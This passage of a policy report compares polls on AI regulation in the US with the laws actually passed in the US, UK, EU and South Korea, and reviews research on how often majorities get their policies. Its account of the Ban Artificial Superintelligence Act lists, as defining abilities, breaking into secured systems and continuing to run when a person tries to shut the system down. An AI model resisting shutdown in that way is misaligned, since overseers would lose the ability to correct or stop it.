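| AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if developers lacked appropriate precautions | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | A new state agency, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups that do not carry out its orders | Opponents only | 28% | 46% |
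| AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 13–14 September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board, and civil actions by the Attorney General | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

Bold Decision's respondents had also just read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and that "burdensome regulations" like the bill might drive companies away. They read nothing in the bill's favour. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, so "small startup companies" was a strange description of them. A spokeswoman for the Chamber replied that the question came from the bill's own text on penalties. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told the magazine it was surprising that such a question had produced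 only 46% opposition.

The institute's question was fairer, but it too made the bill look good. Few people oppose safety tests, and the supporters' case mentioned biological weapons. The support the institute found also varied, from 59% in July to 70% in late August. In May, a poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, had found 77%.

The September poll is the best of these because people on opposite sides of the debate wrote it together. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, worked on the wording with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who is sceptical of AI regulation. When respondents were given a description of the bill, 62% supported it. When they were given each side's arguments more fully, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they were also told of prominent people and groups on each side, including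 Nancy Pelosi against and Elon Musk in favour, the split was 48% to 33%. More Californians favoured the bill than opposed it in every version, but support fell from a majority to a plurality as they were told more about each side.

The two camps also got opposite answers about who should make the rules. In Bold Decision's poll, 51% preferred to leave AI safety to the federal government and 25% to the states. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should act. The condition about Congress probably accounts for much of the difference. Many people may prefer a national law but want a state law until there is one.

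### Experiments that make people choose

Survey experiments can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The study used a conjoint design, in which people compare packages of features. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read similar amounts about the benefits and the risks of AI in that area. Each proposal randomly combined a purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), an author (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both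 on a seven-point scale. Because they had to choose between two proposals, a tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests could not decide their choice. The other features varied at random, so a tendency to pick safety proposals must be due to the safety purpose itself.

People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. The 12-point average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not show a preference between safety and innovation. In the other 57%, they must have picked safety about 60% of the time, a gap of about 21 points (0.12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.21).

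That preference is real, but milder than most polls suggest. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 80% preferred keeping safety rules and 9% preferred faster development. Part of the difference arises because the experiment also covered other countries. The preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in Brazil, South Africa or India, and in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. But Gallup's option for faster development also required people to accept fewer rules on safety and data security, while every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so people could favor innovation without giving up rules.

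The experiment also shows that some people answer surveys carelessly. About 39% failed a check that they had read an instruction, and people picked the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, regardless of its content. Neither problem explains the main result, because the computer listed the safety proposal first as often as second, and the preference for safety was slightly stronger among people who passed the check. Inattention therefore seems to have made people's preferences harder to detect.

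Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from this group, so they may underestimate public caution if they judge it by the people they know rather than by national polls.

The design did not let people vote for having no regulation, although people in all seven countries agreed on average, before the choices began, that AI requires regulation. The proposals also did not state what people would have to give up for safety, so nobody had to weigh that trade-off.

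Other pollsters have mentioned a possible drawback of regulation in their questions, usually losing ground to China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might then lose its lead in AI. More Republicans favoured than opposed such rules, though the margin was smaller than among Democrats or independents. A year earlier, the firm had found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted the country to keep its lead, so they were choosing between two things they valued.

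America's New Majority Project asked people the same question before and after a short reminder of the threat from China. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. People may have guessed the purpose of the second question, which would exaggerate the change. The argument about China was stronger in the 2024 ITIF poll, where the cautious option lost. The wording of that option included a Chinese lead, while the other option mentioned no danger.

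How important people say American leadership in AI is also depends on the wording. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate its importance out of ten, and 72% gave at least a six. Pew Research Center (2026) used words instead of numbers, and only around four in ten called it extremely or very important. Someone who gives a six may mean only "somewhat important", which Pew's figure excludes.

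None of these pollsters asked whether respondents would pay for safety themselves, such as through higher bills or a smaller pension. The polls show that many people would accept their country making slower progress or losing the AI race, but they are weaker evidence of what those people would accept for their own households.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Pollsters introduce AI in different ways. Pew Research Center (2023) told respondents that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) draws on the AIMS survey, which used the term "robots/AIs". Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in a Rethink Priorities poll a few months later. Rethink Priorities suggests that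 Monmouth's phrase may have brought hostile machines to mind, but its own poll also offered more answer options, which may also have contributed to the difference.

When a poll question doesn't describe what it means by AI, people supply their own description. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, and others search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

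Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. The interviews can't establish that, because someone who already dislikes AI may cite jobs and surveillance when asked to explain. The company also presents its interviewing method as the remedy for bad polls. But its result helps explain how people can use a chatbot happily and still want the government to restrain the industry.

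### Which findings survive

Americans prefer some AI regulation to none under almost every wording of the question. In 2017, Morning Consult asked whether they agreed that there should be national regulations on AI, and 71% agreed while 14% disagreed. Results are much the same when people can choose how much regulation they want. In YouGov's May 2023 poll, 35% wanted heavy regulation, 37% wanted some and 8% wanted none. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security tests of the most capable models, to 78%, for mandatory standards over no regulation, and supporters always outnumbered opponents by at least five to two. The exception is Bold Decision's poll, which asked about a single bill and described only its drawbacks, but even there opponents fell short of a majority.

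Whether a majority says AI is moving too fast now depends less on how the question is worded. When polls also let people say the pace was fine, just under half said it was too fast in 2023, but well over half did in the 2026 polls by Pew and YouGov.

The share of people who want to slow AI down is much less certain. In 2023, it ranged from 33% to 82% depending on the question, although more people always favored slowing down than speeding up. Support for a pause ranged from 49%, when the AI Policy Institute asked about a legally enforced one, to 69% in a YouGov poll.

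Support for bans depends most on the alternative. In Public First's poll, 24% thought banning new research into AI was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, a ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation but lost to safety standards. Answers on local data centres followed the same pattern, with 57% supporting a ban if the alternative was data centres with no rules on AI, but only 38% if the alternative included safety rules. About a fifth of these voters, then, backed a ban to reject an unregulated industry and no longer backed it when offered rules.

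## How much policy has followed?

Political scientists call it congruence when the policy in force matches what a majority says it wants. As of December 2026, congruence on AI varies by place and by which policy the public wants. The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious dangers. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a general law on frontier AI, and no government has passed one that requires companies to slow down.

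The table compares five popular demands with the law. "In force" means companies must comply now, and "enacted" means a law has passed but its duties have not yet begun. "Proposed" covers bills, published drafts and formal recommendations from parliamentary committees.

| Demand | US federal | US states | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Proposed | In force in part: California makes large developers publish their own risk assessments | Proposed | In force, though developers test their own models |
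| Independent audits | Proposed | Probably enacted, in Illinois | Proposed | Absent, except in a voluntary code |
| A regulator with powers | Proposed | Enacted in part: New York, from January 2027 | Proposed | In force |
| Company liability | Proposed | In force in part, in California | Proposed | Enacted, with national laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| A slowdown, or a ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Absent | Proposed, as a regulator's power to pause training | Absent |

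People in all these places can already sue a company for ordinary negligence, so the liability row covers only rules written with software or AI in mind.

### Washington's dispute over state laws

Since 2025, the main federal argument about AI law has been over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The argument began when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, wrote that states that enforced them anyway would have lost funding. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, on a motion by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. States could still regulate AI after the vote,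 but it placed no new duties on AI developers.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The order also made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made that point and insisted that his state would go on regulating AI.

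The order achieved little in its first months. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May that the Commerce Department's review and related work at two other agencies had stalled. One of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, voted in July to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

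In a four-page framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. It favored relying on existing agencies over creating an AI regulator. The framework only made recommendations, so it did not bind companies or override state laws. That month, Blackburn published a draft bill that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, its provisions included audits of high-risk systems for political bias, which most people worried about catastrophe had not asked for.

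The most developed proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would also require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the ban, fearing that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

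The draft ran to 269 pages and covered subjects from school curricula to cybersecurity, so as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

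### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Duties grow with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the day it deploys the model, and report serious safety incidents to the government.

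Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would also have to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans. Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the organisation would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack.

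The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use by the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by finding again that the model was dangerous. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary could use this power to stop a dangerous model, but not to slow the industry as a whole.

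In return for these duties, the July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States would keep their general laws, protections for children, and rules for people and businesses that use AI.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with what she calls "floor preemption". If federal law required one audit a year and a state required two, companies could skip the second audit under the July bill but not under the November outline. The new version would also add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Ten days after publishing the outline, Trahan had still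 not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Neither version is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and any bill this Congress has not passed when the next one convenes in January will lapse. Keith reported that at a panel on 1 December, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time. The head of the technology trade group on the panel expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be very comprehensive.

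### Voluntary promises and narrow statutes

The administration came closest to mandatory federal testing in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that it could help people exploit software flaws faster. Officials considered requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to an FDA review. But the executive order that followed set up voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A small Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

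The White House took the same approach with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The accord promises some of the independent auditing that the public favours, but a company that breaks that promise risks only embarrassment.

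Congress has passed narrower statutes. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The defence authorisation act for 2026 includes rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Neither statute sets requirements that developers must meet before training or releasing a powerful model.

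Members of Congress have introduced bills on the stronger demands as well. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

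The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government has created a safety agency. The bill defines superintelligence partly by abilities, including speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. A system could have all three without surpassing people at nearly everything, so the ban may cover systems that a poll respondent would not call superintelligent.

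### What the states require

States have been far more active than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. CCIA had a reason to make state activity look large, because the count appeared in its analysis arguing that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion. The 131 laws also cover many aspects of AI. When CCIA published the count in November 2025, California's SB 53 was probably the only one of them written to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models.

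SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the FRONTIER Act. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

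Under California's law, each company, rather than the state, sets its own risk thresholds and describes its own precautions. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its word. Outsiders can hold a company to its plan, but a company could comply with a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these heavier duties. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A separate California law, AB 316, stops companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

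New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have delayed a release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the rule and brought the law closer to California's.

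Illinois followed with SB 315, a frontier safety bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted in June 2026 that the bill had passed, and by July Trahan's office was calling it a statute. It seems to go further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside audits. Trahan's preemption clause covers such audits as well as disclosure and incident reports, and neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to commission them, so that part of the clause was presumably written with Illinois in mind.

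California legislators have also worked on who should audit AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct from 2027. Neither bill, in that form, would require developers to hire an auditor. Both addressed the problem that a company normally picks and pays the firm that inspects it.

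Utah's HB 286, a bill similar to California's law, would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and, for some chatbots, plans to protect children. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, and told a panel on 1 December that lawmakers were considering mandatory audits.

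Other states have concentrated on how businesses use AI. Connecticut's SB 5 passed with bipartisan support on 1 May 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it although CCIA had asked him to veto it. It sets safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and services that young people use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). These rules address some of the public's concerns about jobs and children but are not aimed at the dangers that frontier laws target, such as help with biological weapons.

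Colorado has moved towards lighter rules. Its 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would also have had to carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature delayed the act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. CCIA's count of enacted laws does not show this kind of change, because a law that weakens earlier AI rules still adds to the total.

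### Britain's promised bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election, and in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a British government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the plan by at least a year to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

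The country was still waiting in November 2026, when the House of Commons' business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee found that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It recommended a separate regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit the release of a model and suspend services. These recommendations, which are so far only advice, cover nearly everything in the table's first column except a general slowdown.

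Ministers have meanwhile tried to add AI powers to a bill on another subject. In September 2026, they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October, they tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

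Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish them if they refuse. She objects that ministers introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. She also warns that Britain depends on foreign models and may get them later if it regulates. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Even on her reading, the clause grants powers that ministers might not use, and the detailed duties would come later.

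Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has taken a greater interest in the subject. On 30 November, he told a committee of MPs that frontier AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected" and brought huge risks. He also acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026).

His main plan is diplomatic. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a proposed "Manchester Compact", under which countries in the G20 group of large economies would agree that people must be able to control AI, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents, and that independent experts must be able to check their work. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the summit is expected to be in Manchester that November, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually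 do about AI risks?* Countries would still have to pass their own laws to bind companies, so this route could be slower than passing a British bill.

### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies have until August 2027 to meet these requirements for models they released before that date.

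The act places extra duties on developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of those in California and the FRONTIER Act. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It asks developers to send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a safety report before release and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators.

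The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The British committee only recommends a power like this, and the FRONTIER Act would give one to an American official for emergencies. The Commission's power covers only the European market, however, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep developing it.

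The EU has also postponed part of the act. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The same law added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The delays were a victory for companies that wanted more time, but they did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

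Some member states have gone further. On 30 September 2026, Italy introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 but kept a broader one on defective products, which covers software and AI. People harmed by a defective system will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but a business whose only loss is money cannot claim. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

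South Korea has also passed a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It also sets rules for labelling AI-generated content and for high-impact uses such as healthcare. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is mostly symbolic for a company that spends billions on computing. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

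### How close the law comes to the polls

Public caution about AI has produced almost no federal law in the United States, but it has produced some law in the European Union and California. Counting jurisdictions may understate the change. Only a few companies train frontier models, and several of the largest are based in California, so that state's disclosure law reaches much of the industry. The companies' safety plans are public, so people outside California can read them too.

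The laws require less of companies than most people said they wanted. The likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute wanted mandatory standards, and a standard is normally something a product can fail, as a car can fail a crash test. Under SB 53, a company writes its own test. The European rules are closer to a true standard because the Commission can judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough, but it has been able to punish failures for only four months.

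The demand for slower development has had the least success. No law in the table limits how fast companies may train more capable models or how capable those models may become. Safety duties might delay a release by weeks while staff write reports and run tests, but a company that meets them can build its next model as fast as its supply of chips allows.

Congress has enacted neither strong standards nor a ban. The lack of a ban is easier to reconcile with public opinion, because most voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred standards to a ban.

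The federal government does restrict AI development in one way, by limiting sales of advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties want stricter limits in this year's defence bill. These rules may well slow Chinese laboratories, but they are meant to protect American security and the country's lead, and they do not limit how fast American companies can develop AI.

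## Why do measures with majority support often fail?

Popular measures often fail in the United States, whatever their subject. Judging whether AI is a special case requires knowing how often majorities get the policies they want. Political scientists have measured this in several ways, and many of their estimates are close to half the time.

### How often majorities get their way

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined what happened to policy after 357 significant shifts in American public opinion, using data from 1935 to 1979. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in about a third. When policy did change, it followed opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy was most likely to follow opinion when the shift was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro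 also concluded that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion.

This design fits AI rather badly because there has been no large swing in opinion for policy to follow. Several of the first polls already showed a majority for caution, and that majority has grown only modestly since.

Other researchers have compared policy with majority opinion at a single point in time. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips did this for 39 policies in all 50 states. Few polls interview enough people in a small state to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips estimated each state's opinion from national surveys and the state's demographic make-up. States were more likely to have adopted a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time.

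State policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues. A follow-up, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, confirmed the shortfall with newer data but found some improvement on seven prominent questions of health and immigration policy. States were also more likely to follow public opinion when the majority was large. Many of the majorities for AI safety rules are large, which should help, but Lax and Phillips' result suggests that the rules also need public attention.

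A state that follows the majority on half of yes-or-no questions does no better than chance, since tossing a coin would give the same result. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka studied ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that states chose the majority's policy 59% of the time, nine percentage points better than chance.

Individual legislators side with the majority a little more often. Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws in nine states with majority opinion in their districts, which was possible because citizens had forced referendums on those laws. The legislators had sided with the majority 66% of the time. People collect signatures against laws they dislike, so these laws were probably more contentious than most.

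Congruence studies also count a success when a majority wants no change and nothing happens. Most of what the public wants on AI would be new law, so the closest comparison is a set of 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. The political scientist Martin Gilens and his team collected the questions and checked whether each change happened within four years. It did in 588 cases, or 33%.

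Bashir (2015) reanalysed these data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. Changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened only 47% of the time, about twice the 23% rate for changes that neither middle-income nor affluent Americans favoured.

### The dispute over whose support counts

Gilens and Benjamin Page drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Their model estimated how strongly the chance of a policy change depended on support from people at the middle of the income range, people at the 90th percentile, and organised interest groups. Middle-income support had a substantial coefficient of 0.64 on its own, but this fell to 0.03 when the model included all three groups. The coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were then 0.76 and 0.56. They argued that ordinary citizens got what they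 wanted mostly when richer people wanted it too, and newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

The AI polls would hardly matter if middle-income people had essentially no influence on policy. But they agree with the affluent so often that it is hard to separate the two groups' influence statistically. The correlation between the groups' support for policies was 0.94, which Gilens and Page reduced to 0.78 by correcting for survey error. Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which he had set the middle group's true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method estimated that the middle group had essentially no influence.

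He also found that middle-income Americans got their way on 47% of the 185 questions on which the two groups took opposite sides. That figure overstates their influence, because they were more likely than the other group to want no change, which is what happens when Congress does nothing.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a different fault in Gilens' earlier work. Gilens had compared rich and poor using only the questions on which their support differed by more than ten points. Suppose 60% of the affluent and 45% of the poor favour one proposal, while the figures for another are reversed. If the first is more likely to pass for an unrelated reason, success will appear to rise with the support of the affluent and fall with the support of the poor, even if legislators considered neither group's views. Statisticians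 call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern inside each group. When Enns separated the proposals more popular with the affluent from those more popular with the poor, more popular proposals were more likely to pass within each set.

Enns then compared the influence of organised interests with that of the public as a whole, instead of dividing the public by income. The odds of policy change were about 22 times as high (e^3.11) for the most popular proposals as for the least popular, and about 11 times as high (e^2.37) for proposals with the strongest business support as for those with the strongest business opposition. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Enns grants that nobody can know whether this is the true model, but the results suggest that both public opinion and business pressure matter.

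The disagreement is partly about how content people should be with these results. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that the middle class mostly gets the policies it would get if politicians listened to it, because the affluent rank proposals in much the same order. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns quotes Gilens' answer that there is too little of this coincidence for middle-income Americans to be satisfied, and replies that he never claimed they were consistently satisfied.

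The opposition that matters on AI comes from a few companies and very rich investors, and Gilens' data do not cover them. His "affluent" group starts at a family income of about $155,000 in 2022 dollars. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. The gap between this group and middle-income people is probably not the important one for AI, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes also favoured safety rules, though less strongly than others.

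### What an observer should have expected

In Gilens' data, proposals with 80% support failed to become policy within four years 53% of the time. Most popular AI measures have had 60% to 80% support, so someone guessing in the summer of 2023 might have given each a 40% chance of becoming federal law by the summer of 2027, which is still more than half a year away.

Congress has passed none of the five demands compared in the previous section. These demands are not independent. The FRONTIER Act alone contains testing duties, audits and a new regulating official, and whatever blocks the bill blocks all three, so it is more accurate to count one or two chances than five. If each chance had a 40% probability of success, the probability of no federal law would be between 36% and 60%, compared with about 8% (0.6⁵) for five independent demands. Congress' record on AI is therefore quite ordinary,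 though disappointing for the majority.

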